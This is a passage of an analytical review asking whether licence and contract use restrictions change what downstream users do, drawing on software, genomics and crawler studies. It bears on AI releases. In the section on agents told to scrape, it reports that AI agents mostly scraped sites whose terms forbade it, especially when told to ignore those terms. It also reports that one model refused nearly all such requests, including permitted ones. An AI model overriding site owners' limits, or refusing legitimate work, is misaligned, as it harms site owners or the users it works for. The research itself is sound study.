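# Do contractual use restrictions change what downstream users do? Evidence from software, data and biotechnology, and its bearing on AI model releases

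## What a use restriction is and how it might change behaviour

A use restriction is a term in a licence or contract that forbids or limits certain uses of something the recipient may otherwise use. For example, a games company lets customers play its game but forbids them to run bots in it, or a university sends a cell line to another laboratory on the condition that nobody there puts it into a patient. Suppliers (whoever provides the software, data, material or model and sets the terms) have written such clauses for decades, and companies that release AI models now do too.

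Some of those companies, and some legislators, treat the clauses as a safeguard. When a US government agency asked in 2024 about the risks of AI models that anyone can download, Meta pointed to Llama 2's use policy, which prohibits specific high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to include certain terms in their licences. Henderson and Lemley describe both cases in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) and doubt that such terms would hold up in court.

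A use restriction can change what people do even if a court would not enforce it, because they may believe it is binding or agree with it. An enforceable restriction has no effect on behaviour if nobody reads it and nobody checks whether users comply.

### The instruments and what they forbid

A licence is a rights holder's permission to do something the law would otherwise reserve to that holder, such as copying a program. The *JSON License* (2002), a software licence, grants nearly every right a programmer could want but adds a restriction on use: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

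Terms of service are the contract a customer accepts to use an online service. OpenAI's *Education Terms*, for instance, prohibit customers from using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Many suppliers also have an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the licence or terms of service make part of the contract. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by Henderson and Lemley, barred using ChatGPT to "promote violence, hatred or the suffering of others".

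In the life sciences, use restrictions are usually set out in a material transfer agreement (MTA), a contract under which one institution transfers research materials, and sometimes data, to another. The standard US form is the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued so that universities would not have to negotiate every transfer from scratch. An institution signs it once, and each later transfer needs only a short letter. Under the agreement, the material "is to be used solely for teaching and academic research purposes".

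A data use agreement similarly restricts what people may do with a dataset. To get controlled-access human genomic data from the NIH, researchers must accept its *Data Use Certification Agreement*, in which they "agree to make no attempt to identify or contact" the people who gave the samples, or their families.

These clauses have different purposes. OpenAI's ban on competing models protects revenue. The research-only clause in the standard MTA mostly does too, since a recipient who wants to use the material commercially may need to negotiate a paid licence. Open-source licences often protect credit by requiring anyone who passes the code on to keep the authors' names attached. The ban on identifying research participants is meant to prevent harm. In software and AI, licence clauses that forbid harmful kinds of use, such as surveillance, are called behavioural-use clauses.

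One document often contains both. The standard MTA has a research-only clause, and the next line forbids use in human subjects without the provider's written consent. A single clause can also serve two purposes, such as the games company Blizzard's ban on bots in its World of Warcraft terms. Other players complained that bots were cheating, and Blizzard stood to lose money when customers used them to finish the game sooner.

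The distinction matters because most of the evidence concerns clauses that protect money or credit, while most of the interest in AI licences concerns harm, and the results may not carry over. A supplier that loses sales through a breach has a reason to look for breaches and a loss to claim for. When a user harms a stranger, the stranger bears the loss, and the supplier may never hear of it. For this reason, harm clauses are probably less effective than evidence from revenue clauses suggests. Conscience may have the opposite effect, since many people who wouldn't mind missing a licence fee would be reluctant to expose a patient's identity.

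### Whom a contract binds, and what a breach costs

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it, whereas copyright and patents hold against everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a user who posts an AI model's output online. If a competitor finds the output there and trains a rival model on it, the AI company's terms don't bind the competitor, because it never agreed to them.

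A downstream user is anyone who receives a product from the supplier or from an earlier recipient, but only those who dealt with the supplier have promised it anything. Suppliers commonly address this with a flow-down clause, which requires each recipient to impose the same restrictions on the next. The standard MTA has one. A laboratory that makes something new from the provider's material may pass it to other nonprofit institutions, but only under the same agreement or one at least as protective of the provider. If anyone asks for the unmodified material, the laboratory must refer them to the provider. The genomic data agreement also avoids relying on recipients to pass on the terms. Approved users may not share the data with anyone outside the approved request unless NIH consents in writing, and collaborators at another institution must file their own request.

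All these arrangements rely on each recipient getting the next one to agree to the terms, and they fail the first time someone neglects to do so. If a second laboratory gives the material to a third without any paperwork, the second has broken its contract, but the third has agreed to nothing. When NIH published the standard MTA, it warned that the terms might not bind an organisation that had never signed. Such lapses are more likely with digital goods. Henderson and Lemley observe that researchers regularly re-upload AI models under different licences from the originals. Courts have occasionally enforced a restriction against later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but they are generally reluctant to do so.

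A smaller version of the same problem arises inside institutions. An authorised officer of the university has to sign a material transfer agreement (MTA), but the scientist carries out most of its obligations. COGR's *Materials Transfer in Academia* (2021), a guide from an association of American research universities, mentions that some institutions ask the scientist to sign as well, as an acknowledgement. At institutions that don't, the scientist may never have seen the agreement, despite being the person best placed to breach it.

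What happens after a breach depends on whether the licence term is a condition or a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. If it is a condition, the user has permission only while meeting it. A user who breaks it has no permission, so any copying is copyright infringement, and the owner can ask a court for an injunction ordering the user to stop. A user who breaks a covenant still has permission, and the supplier can sue only for breach of contract. The usual remedy is damages, which is money to make up for whatever loss the supplier can prove.

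The leading American case on the subject concerned DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen ran the volunteer project that gave it away under a free licence called the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program and admitted that it had copied, modified and distributed parts of DecoderPro. Its files left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court considered the licence so broad that these omissions could only be a breach of contract, and refused to order the company to stop while the case went on.

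The Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), because the licence granted its rights "provided that" users did certain things, and under California law those words typically signal a condition. The judges also reasoned that such terms "might well be rendered meaningless" without injunctions, since the software was free and any estimate of the loss from a missing credit line would be close to guesswork. At the hearing both sides conceded that there might be no way to calculate contract damages. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Jacobsen was entitled to an injunction, and noted in passing that another court had begun to question the rule that made early injunctions easy to get in copyright cases.

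Two years later a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, limited how far a supplier can take this. Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a bot that plays the duller parts of World of Warcraft for its owner, and his company MDY took in $3.5 million from it within a few years. Blizzard's terms forbade bots. Donnelly could be liable for helping players infringe copyright only if the players who ran Glider were infringing it themselves, and the trial court held that they were, as the law-journal article *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* recounts.

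The Ninth Circuit disagreed in December 2010. The law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) sets out the test in MDY v. Blizzard. Breaking a licence term is infringement only if the user goes beyond the licence in a way that involves one of the rights copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, altering or distributing the work. Glider did not copy or alter the game, so the bot ban was a promise. Without this limit, the court reasoned, a software owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement". Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe* gives a ban on distributing copies as an example of a possible condition, and a ban on harassing other players as an example of a promise. Blizzard's claim under a separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, survived,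 and it could still pursue a claim against Donnelly for interfering with its contracts.

Proskauer considers the results of the two cases consistent, because Jacobsen's licence attached its terms to modifying and distributing code, which are plainly an owner's rights. For harm clauses the combination is bad news. The JSON License lists its Good-not-Evil line under the heading of "conditions", which would count for something under Jacobsen. But running a program for evil ends copies nothing that running it for good ends does not, so a court that followed MDY would probably call the line a promise whatever the licence calls it. The same goes for most clauses against harassment, surveillance or disinformation. They end up where the remedy is weakest, with a supplier trying to prove its own financial loss from an injury to somebody else. (For AI models there is the further doubt whether copyright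 covers the trained parameters at all.)

### Five routes to an effect

None of this settles whether a restriction works, because court enforcement is only one of at least five ways it can change behaviour. These ways depend on different conditions.

The cheapest way a use restriction can change behaviour is by informing users, since the supplier spends nothing on enforcement. Some people do a forbidden thing because they don't realise anyone objects, and a clause tells them. This works only if they read the clause and understand it. A geneticist can tell what a ban on identifying or contacting participants rules out, but a programmer learns very little from a software licence that requires use for "Good, not Evil".

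Most people who ask whether a licence is effective are asking whether users fear being penalised for breaching it. AI companies have little record of enforcing their licences. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that makers of AI models had suspended some accounts but had never sought money from a user or an injunction against one.

Screening happens before a user gets access. To obtain controlled genomic data, a senior researcher describes the project in a paragraph or two, an official at the researcher's institution vouches for it, and a committee decides whether to grant access. NIH may reject a request for any reason. Screening can produce a well-behaved set of users by changing who gets access, even if it doesn't change how any of them behaves. The contract still plays a part, because its terms give the committee a standard for judging applications.

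A use restriction can also be enforced by a gatekeeper, a party able to withhold continued access, supply or service from a user who breaks the terms. NIH can immediately suspend a violator's access to every controlled genomic dataset under its data-sharing policy, including those the violator handled properly, and it grants access for only a year at a time. California's statute requires an AI supplier to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. A gatekeeper can act without going to court, but it has leverage only if the user still wants something from it. Users who already have a file on their own disk can keep using it after losing access. The gatekeeper also needs a way to detect the breach. Blizzard ran a program called Warden that checked players' computers for banned software and shut out those that had it. Warden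 caught one such program, Glider, only some of the time and was expensive to maintain.

In substitution, the user obeys the term but moves to another product or supplier to pursue the forbidden use. This change in behaviour may satisfy a supplier worried about its revenue or reputation, but it does little to prevent harm unless the substitute is worse, slower or more expensive. How easily users can switch varies a great deal. COGR notes that a critical research material often has only one source, whereas a popular program or AI model usually has rivals.

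### When breaking the term pays

Fear of sanction lends itself to a rough calculation. A self-interested user complies when

b < p × e × L + m

Here b is what the user gains from the breach, p is the chance that the supplier detects it, e is the chance that the supplier acts after detecting it, and L is the loss the user then suffers. The burden the breach puts on the user even if nobody finds out is m, which covers guilt, worry and the trouble of hiding the breach from colleagues.

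In this example, which uses invented figures, a small firm has a dataset licensed for research only and could make $50,000 by using it in a product. The supplier has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and, if it notices, a 20 per cent chance of taking legal action, which would cost the firm $500,000. The expected sanction is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $5,000. Breaching the licence would also bother the owner as much as losing $10,000. The total of $15,000 is less than the $50,000 gain, so the firm uses the data. The table varies p and m and holds everything else constant.

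| Case | p | m | p × e × L + m | Outcome when b is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $10,000 | $15,000 | Breach |
| Four times the detection | 20% | $10,000 | $30,000 | Breach |
| Ten times the detection | 50% | $10,000 | $60,000 | Compliance |
| Stronger scruples | 5% | $30,000 | $35,000 | Breach |
| Very strong scruples | 5% | $50,000 | $55,000 | Compliance |
| Very strong scruples, no detection | 0% | $60,000 | $60,000 | Compliance |

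Because p, e and L are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole product. In the example, the supplier has to detect more than 40 per cent of breaches to deter the firm. If it cannot, it would need a penalty above $4 million. The effect of scruples does not depend on p, e or L, which is why a community with strong norms can obey a rule that nobody polices.

The law described above affects L. If the term is a mere promise and the provable loss is $20,000, then even if a breach is certain to be detected and acted on, the firm weighs only that $20,000 plus the $10,000 of scruples, and it still breaches. The concession in Jacobsen that contract damages might be incalculable suggests that L is close to zero unless an injunction is available.

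The value of e depends on the supplier's own interests. Henderson and Lemley suspect that AI companies hesitate to sue partly because they scrape other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and would rather not help establish that such terms are binding. In academic science, according to COGR, nobody needs to look at the terms again after the vast majority of transfers. A gatekeeper improves the odds mainly by raising e, since closing an account is far cheaper than a lawsuit.

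The formula is incomplete because people act on the chance of detection they perceive, which may be far from the actual chance. Someone who has never read the clause perceives no risk at all. In an institution, the person who gains from a breach can also be different from the one who bears the loss, as when a scientist publishes a paper and the university has to deal with the legal complaint.

### Compliance is not effect

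Part of m would exist without any contract. Most geneticists, for example, would not try to identify an anonymous research participant even if no agreement forbade it. The clause changes the behaviour only of users who would do what it forbids if it were absent but comply when it is present, and that group may be small.

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what users do under the term and what they would have done without it. A compliance rate, the share of users or transfers found to obey a term by a stated method of checking, is therefore little evidence of that effect by itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people download a dataset and 900 of them have no interest in the forbidden use. Of the other 100, the term dissuades 60 and 40 go ahead. Compliance is 96 per cent, but it would have been 90 per cent even if the term had dissuaded no one, so the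 term changed what 60 people out of 1,000 did with the dataset. If 30 of those 60 then did the same thing with somebody else's data, the term reduced the total number of cases of the forbidden use by only 30.

A high compliance rate can therefore occur when a term has no effect, and a lower rate can occur when it has a large one. If nearly everyone wants the forbidden use and half of them obey the term, it has changed what many users do. To tell these situations apart, an investigator needs some evidence of how similar users behave without the term, or how the same users behaved before it was introduced or after it was removed.

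Counts of recorded violations have a different defect. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the 40 violators above would produce about two entries in the supplier's log. If the entries are genuine, the log gives a lower bound on the number of breaches, but it doesn't show how many went unrecorded. Under the genomic data agreement, for example, users must notify NIH of a violation within 24 hours of identifying it, so many of the recorded violations come from people who noticed and reported their own mistakes. Someone who broke the rules on purpose has a strong incentive not to report it. A growing log is also ambiguous, since it may reflect more breaches or only better reporting.

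Several kinds of evidence bear on these quantities. Controlled experiments can measure an effect directly by showing a term to some readers or web crawlers and not to others, though usually over a short time and with low stakes. Natural experiments in genomics, mouse research and database software compare what people did with and without a restriction, or before and after it was lifted. They come closest to showing what people would have done without the restriction in their ordinary work. Surveys of scientists and farmers cover motives and private conduct, but rely on what people will admit. Farm inspections and audits of code and datasets examine conduct directly and yield compliance rates. Incident records from genetic and health databases, along with lawsuits and cases of suppliers cutting customers off, show which breaches came to light and what happened to the people responsible, but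 not how many breaches went undetected.

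## Controlled experiments on readers of terms and on web crawlers

### Whether users learn of a term

A use restriction can inform only the people who read it, and software buyers almost never do. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sell software online. One or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because finding the licence took almost no effort, Bakos and colleagues attributed the low readership to the effort of reading and understanding it. The study provides a very low baseline for readership, but it is observational, and its browsing records would miss a buyer who read the licence later, while installing the program.

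People read little of the terms even when they are on the screen. For *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. About 74 per cent chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. Everyone was shown the terms of service, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed. Those terms let NameDrop share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and took each user's first-born child as payment. These clauses were missed by 98 per cent of participants. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch later ran a similar sign-up with 500 adults aged 50 or over, and 83 per cent agreed to terms that demanded a kidney or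 an eyeball, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*.

In both studies, people clicked through a standard form with little to lose. The results probably carry over well to a program or dataset that anyone can download after ticking a box. They are a poor guide to an agreement that a university officer signs or an application that a committee reviews, where someone is responsible for reading the terms.

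### Terms without legal force

A term may influence people who know about it even if no court would enforce it. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) reports experiments on unenforceable clauses in residential leases, which found that such clauses harm tenants. In an earlier sample of 70 leases from the Boston area, 51 had at least one such clause, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. An unenforceable clause can harm tenants only if they act on it, for example by paying for a repair that the landlord owes, so some people evidently obey terms that have no legal force.

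Employees make a similar mistake about noncompetes, clauses in which a worker promises not to join a competitor after leaving. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe a noncompete is enforceable even when it clearly isn't. This belief likely causes them to pass up better jobs, and it makes them think their employer is more likely to sue. In an experiment, the researchers then told employees whether their own clause was enforceable. This had an effect, but employees still gave an unenforceable noncompete some weight when deciding whether to take a new job. Fear of losing in court therefore seems to explain only part of the effect of noncompetes. Some employees may feel bound by their promise, and others may not have believed the researchers.

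The best evidence that a clause can change real conduct also comes from employment. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two finance firms to randomize which of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters contained a noncompete. Random assignment removes the concern that people who accept restrictive contracts differ from those who don't. Removing the clause raised movement between the competing employers by 30 to 57 per cent. Many workers seem to have been unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended, which suggests that a well-timed reminder can influence people when the original document did not.

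Employers say they need noncompetes to protect confidential information. Cowgill and colleagues found that the clause affected whether workers joined competitors, but they found no evidence that freeing workers from it led to leaks, and they had enough data to reject even small effects. A licence that stops some users from taking up a forbidden use might likewise do little to prevent the harm that concerns its supplier.

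Only some of this evidence about tenants and employees carries over to software users. Licensees probably also obey clauses they wrongly think are binding, at least if they are individuals or small laboratories without a lawyer to ask. The size of the effect probably differs, because a landlord or an employer knows who the other party is and has a fair chance of noticing a breach. A new job, for example, is hard to hide. Someone who downloads a dataset may be a stranger to the supplier and can use it in private.

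### Crawlers and robots.txt

Web crawlers, programs that visit websites and download their pages, are in one respect easier to study than people, because the server logs every request and researchers don't have to rely on what users report. Researchers can also change a site's rule for crawlers and observe how the crawlers respond.

The rule is in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each automated visitor may or may not fetch. A site owner who wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, writes its name with the line "Disallow: /" below it. Site owners can also use the file to ask crawlers to wait a certain time between requests.

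A robots.txt file states a site owner's wishes and is not clearly a contract. A crawler can download a whole site without agreeing to anything or even opening the file, and compliance has been voluntary since the convention began in 1994. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes robots.txt as not legally binding, while *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) groups it with terms of service as a binding contract. This doubt about its status makes robots.txt a fair stand-in for a licence term that users know nobody is likely to enforce.

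Kim and colleagues tested four versions of the robots.txt file on a busy website at Duke University in early 2025, each for two weeks. The first was the site's usual file, which asked crawlers to avoid only a few pages. The second also asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third asked them to avoid everything except one directory, and the fourth asked them to avoid the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines. Each version received between about 111,000 and 119,000 visits.

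For each bot, the researchers calculated the share of its requests that fitted the rule. For the delay rule, they used the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They then calculated the same share for the two weeks under the usual file, when the rule was not in force. The difference is an estimate of the rule's effect.

Average compliance was 62 per cent with the delay, 31 per cent with the one-directory rule and 26 per cent with the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. As a statement about compliance rates this is right, but many bots had been waiting 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. Counting changes in behaviour gives a different ranking. Their significance tests cover 27 common bots. Compliance rose significantly for six of them after the delay request, and for 12 under each of the stricter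 rules. (A significant rise can still be tiny. One scraping tool went from roughly zero to 1.2 per cent under the full ban.)

The table gives the compliance rates of six bots. "Up" or "down" marks a statistically significant change from the usual file.

| Bot and operator | Operator promises to obey | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63%, up | 31%, up | 100%, up |
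| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100%, up | 100%, up |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 93% | 90%, up | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40%, down | 0%, down | 3% |
| Python-requests (anyone) | Unknown | 46%, up | 5%, up | 1% |

Applebot met the requested delay about as often before the request as after it, so its 84 per cent rate doesn't show that the request had an effect. Python-requests, a free programming tool that anyone can use to write a scraper, met the delay less than half the time, but that was a large improvement on its earlier rate. The published promises predict behaviour only roughly, since Apple's bot mostly ignored the full ban and Perplexity's mostly kept to the one open directory.

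The experiment covered one site, introduced the rules in a fixed order, and had no comparison site that kept the old file, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from that of anything else that changed over those weeks. Some of the shifts are hard to attribute to the rules. For example, HeadlessChrome, an automated browser popular with scrapers, kept to the 30-second gap less often after the rule requesting it took effect. The researchers also excluded any bot with fewer than five visits under one of the versions, which could leave out the most compliant bots because they stopped visiting after reading the ban.

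Nine of 34 bots never opened robots.txt during the delay test, and in each of the stricter tests 15 of 47 never opened it. On three other university sites, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. Even a bot that would obey stricter rules may therefore take a long time to respond after a site owner introduces them.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, built two small websites and monitored them for six months. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers, and the other's banned AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Applebot. Bytespider fetched the file but crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User, which retrieves pages when someone using ChatGPT asks about them, visited once without fetching the file, and the researchers could not determine why.

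Liu and colleagues also tested assistants directly by asking them to fetch the forbidden pages. ChatGPT's own crawler and Meta's both checked robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. Liu and colleagues then tried the top 5,000 apps by outside developers in ChatGPT's store and found 23 crawlers that belonged to the apps rather than to ChatGPT. One read robots.txt and complied with it, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually skipped the file, and the other 20 never requested it.

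Neither site had an unrestricted copy for comparison, so these figures measure compliance rather than the effect of the ban. But a crawler that fetches the ban and then leaves would probably have taken the pages without it. The gap between the well-known companies and the app developers is what one would expect if reputation is a major reason for compliance, since OpenAI's name is in the server log and few people would recognise an app developer's. Applebot obeyed in the study of small sites but mostly didn't in the Duke study, so a bot's behaviour on one site may not predict its behaviour on another.

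### People and AI agents told to scrape

Crawlers follow fixed code, but an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) can read a site's terms and decide whether to follow them. Imperial and colleagues asked both people and agents to scrape the front pages of popular websites, and varied the information they provided about the rules.

In the human part, 180 paid online participants each saw 15 websites and chose whether to press a button that would scrape each one. Where the site prohibited scraping, people given a bare instruction declined 48.9 per cent of the time. A second group, given links to the terms and to robots.txt, declined 57.3 per cent of the time. A third group, given the full text and a warning that they were legally required to comply, declined 65.1 per cent of the time. On sites with no prohibition, refusals rose from 38.9 per cent in the first group to 45.8 per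 cent in the third, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full text and warning therefore added about 16 percentage points where scraping was prohibited and perhaps 7 where it was not, so part of their effect may have been to make people nervous about scraping in general.

Where a site's terms prohibited scraping, participants who opened the terms declined to scrape more often than those who didn't (67.1 against 55.7 per cent). Reading the terms may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to open them, and careful people may both read more and scrape less.

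The six agents, built on models current in early 2026, were much less cautious. When simply told to scrape 1,626 sites that prohibited it, five agents scraped almost all of the sites, while Grok 4.2 did not scrape 11 per cent of them. Pasting the text of the terms and robots.txt into the instruction raised compliance above 70 per cent for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but left Qwen3 Max at 2.9 per cent.

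Giving the agents links to the documents worked far less well, although most of them followed the links. GPT-5.2 opened the terms of service in 82.8 per cent of cases and complied in 14.2 per cent. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of violations. In almost 70 per cent of those where the agent gave a reason, it had noted that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. This mistake was easy to make because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping only in their terms. A supplier's restriction can therefore fail if it appears in one document but not in a more visible one, even when the user reads both.

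### Traffic figures from firms that sell bot controls

The newest measurements come from companies that sell related services, and they differ widely. *The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, draws on more than 5,000 customer websites and reports that bots follow robots.txt at a rate of 98.5 per cent. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, reports lower compliance. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) takes its figure from TollBit's report on the first half of the year. An earlier TollBit series, cited in TinyFish's *A Text File and a Handshake*, shows the share of bots ignoring robots.txt rising from 3.3 per cent to nearly 13 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2025.

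Each firm's figure helps it sell its product, but both could be accurate. Known Agents counts every kind of bot it can identify, including search and marketing crawlers whose operators have good reasons to keep good relations with site owners. TollBit's 15 per cent covers only AI programs that fetch a page to answer somebody's question. Both counts may miss scrapers that pose as ordinary visitors, and Digiday notes that many scrapers are indistinguishable from people. Neither firm compares its figure with what the same bots would have fetched without the rule, so these figures cannot show that the rule had an effect.

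OpenAI's policy appears to have changed since the academic tests. Both Kim's group and Liu's recorded a promise from OpenAI that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt. OpenAI now states in its documentation that, because a person started the request, "robots.txt rules may not apply", as quoted in Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. Anthropic still promises that all three of its bots will comply. Many developers have made no such promise. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to terms, cites a survey of 30 deployed agents in which only six explicitly stated that their crawlers respect the file. Operators can stop complying when they no longer find it worthwhile, so the results of a 2024 test can't be assumed to hold for the same bot in 2026.

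### Users who mean to break the rule

Most of the people in these experiments had little to gain from a breach. The NameDrop students wanted to finish a sign-up form, and the people deciding whether to scrape had no use for the pages. The recruiters are the main exception, since moving to the competitor meant real pay. The other experiments on people therefore provide evidence about attention and belief, but not about whether scruples or fear would stop someone who could gain $50,000 from a breach. A researcher also could not ethically recruit people to identify anonymous patients to test whether a clause stops them.

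The crawler logs contain some deliberate evasion. A bot chooses the name it gives to a website, so a scraper can call itself Googlebot to get the access that sites give Googlebot. Kim and colleagues checked which networks each bot's requests came from and found possible impostors behind 18 well-known names. The numbers were small, at most 381 of 15,132 visits for the Chinese search crawler Baiduspider. But the university had already filtered out suspected impostors, so the true number of attempts was probably higher.

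Imperial and colleagues came closest to testing a determined user when they told the agents to ignore each site's robots.txt and terms. Four of the six agents then complied with the site's prohibition less than 12 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 41.6 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7 per cent of the time. It also refused 98.5 per cent of the time on sites that had no prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the words "ignore the website's robots.txt and terms of use" rather than to any site's rules. Requests for the page that left those words out nearly always succeeded.

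## Natural experiments in genomics, mouse research and database software

A natural experiment uses a change that somebody made for other reasons. Here, a supplier imposes or lifts a restriction on some products at a time unrelated to what users were about to do. Researchers then compare use of those products before and after the change with use of a control group of similar products whose terms stayed the same. The comparison can cover years of work in which users have real money or careers at stake.

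The control group matters because use also changes for reasons unrelated to the restriction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on a restricted material are cited 100 times a year, and that citations fall to 90 after the supplier lifts the restriction. If citations of papers on similar unrestricted materials fell from 100 to 70 over the same period, citations for the restricted material would probably have fallen to 70 too, so lifting the restriction raised them by about 29 per cent. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same path had the terms not changed.

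### Celera's gene sequences

Two rival projects sequenced the human genome around 2000. The public Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post each sequence online within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera, a company that began sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001, released its data under a contract. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010 working paper; Journal of Political Economy, 2013) measured how that contract affected later research.

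Anyone who agreed not to commercialise or redistribute Celera's data could view it on the company's website or get it on a free DVD. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish what they found. Larger institutions paid for access. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence with Celera.

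These terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, because scientists could then get the sequence without dealing with Celera. The public project had sequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003, as people in the field had expected since 2001. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said drug companies still signed up because they "didn't want to wait for it".

Williams assembled records on 27,882 genes, including 1,682 that were once available only from Celera. The records show how many papers examined each gene's links to diseases and other traits, whether scientists had found such a link, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it. Between 2001 and 2009, an average of 1.2 papers examined each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered tests for 3.0 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the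 others.

This simple comparison exaggerates the effect of the contract. The public project had given priority to genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this by controlling for the number of papers published on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000. The gap in papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33, and the gap in tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Relative to the average for all genes, the adjusted gaps are about 15 per cent for papers and 23 per cent for tests.

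A second comparison follows the same gene over time:

outcome(g, y) = α + δ(g) + γ(y) + β × celera(g, y) + ε(g, y)

Here g is a gene and y is a year. The variable celera(g, y) equals 1 in years when only Celera had sequenced the gene, and 0 otherwise. The term δ(g) captures everything about a gene that stays constant, including its medical promise, and γ(y) captures whatever affected all genes in a given year, such as research funding. The constant α is the baseline, and ε(g, y) is the remaining unexplained variation. The coefficient β is the change in the outcome associated with Celera's terms.

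The estimate of β for papers is −0.109, which means that a gene under Celera's terms attracted about 0.11 fewer papers a year, a drop of about 45 per cent relative to the average of 0.24. The chance that scientists had found at least a tentative link between the gene and a trait was 8.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 38 per cent. Papers on a gene increased in the first year after it became public and then stayed at the higher level. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers until the restriction lapsed, the number would have risen briefly and then fallen.

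This method can't rule out that research on Celera's genes was already catching up for some other reason, so Williams also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. The number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it would be, so which genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. Papers increased in 2002 for the first group and in 2003 for the second. The second group caught up in papers per year, but through 2009 a smaller share of its genes had a known link to a trait. That difference was not statistically significant in every year. The extra year of restriction seems to have set knowledge of these genes back by about a year, and scientists had not made up the difference six years later.

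Williams estimates the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30 per cent. The evidence is stronger for research than for diagnostic tests, because the records show which tests existed in 2009 but not when each one appeared. The result for tests therefore depends on comparing different genes.

Much of the missing research was work that the terms allowed. Celera placed no formal limits on academic studies, yet fewer papers appeared. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to commercialise their results. Companies could get permission, but they had to describe their idea to Celera, which was developing genetic products itself and could have copied it. They usually negotiated after paying for the research, when they had little bargaining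 power. The 20 to 30 per cent reduction therefore includes the effects of misunderstanding, caution and the difficulty of bargaining.

Celera was also applying for patents on its genes. Most of the applications failed, but nobody could have known that at the time, and some researchers may have been avoiding a future patent more than the existing contract. Others may have switched to different genes, in which case total genetic research fell by less than the estimates suggest. Researchers also had unusually little to gain from breaching the contract, since they could get the same sequence free by waiting a year or two.

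### DuPont's engineered mice

Mouse geneticists faced stricter terms. Laboratories study diseases in mice with particular genes added, deleted or switched off, and in the 1990s DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. The Onco method produced mice prone to cancer and other diseases, and the Cre-lox method turned off genes in chosen tissues. DuPont required laboratories that used these mice to take a licence, which limited informal exchange of mice between scientists and required annual progress reports on experiments. The licence also gave DuPont a "reach-through right" to revenue from any commercial product resulting from the work.

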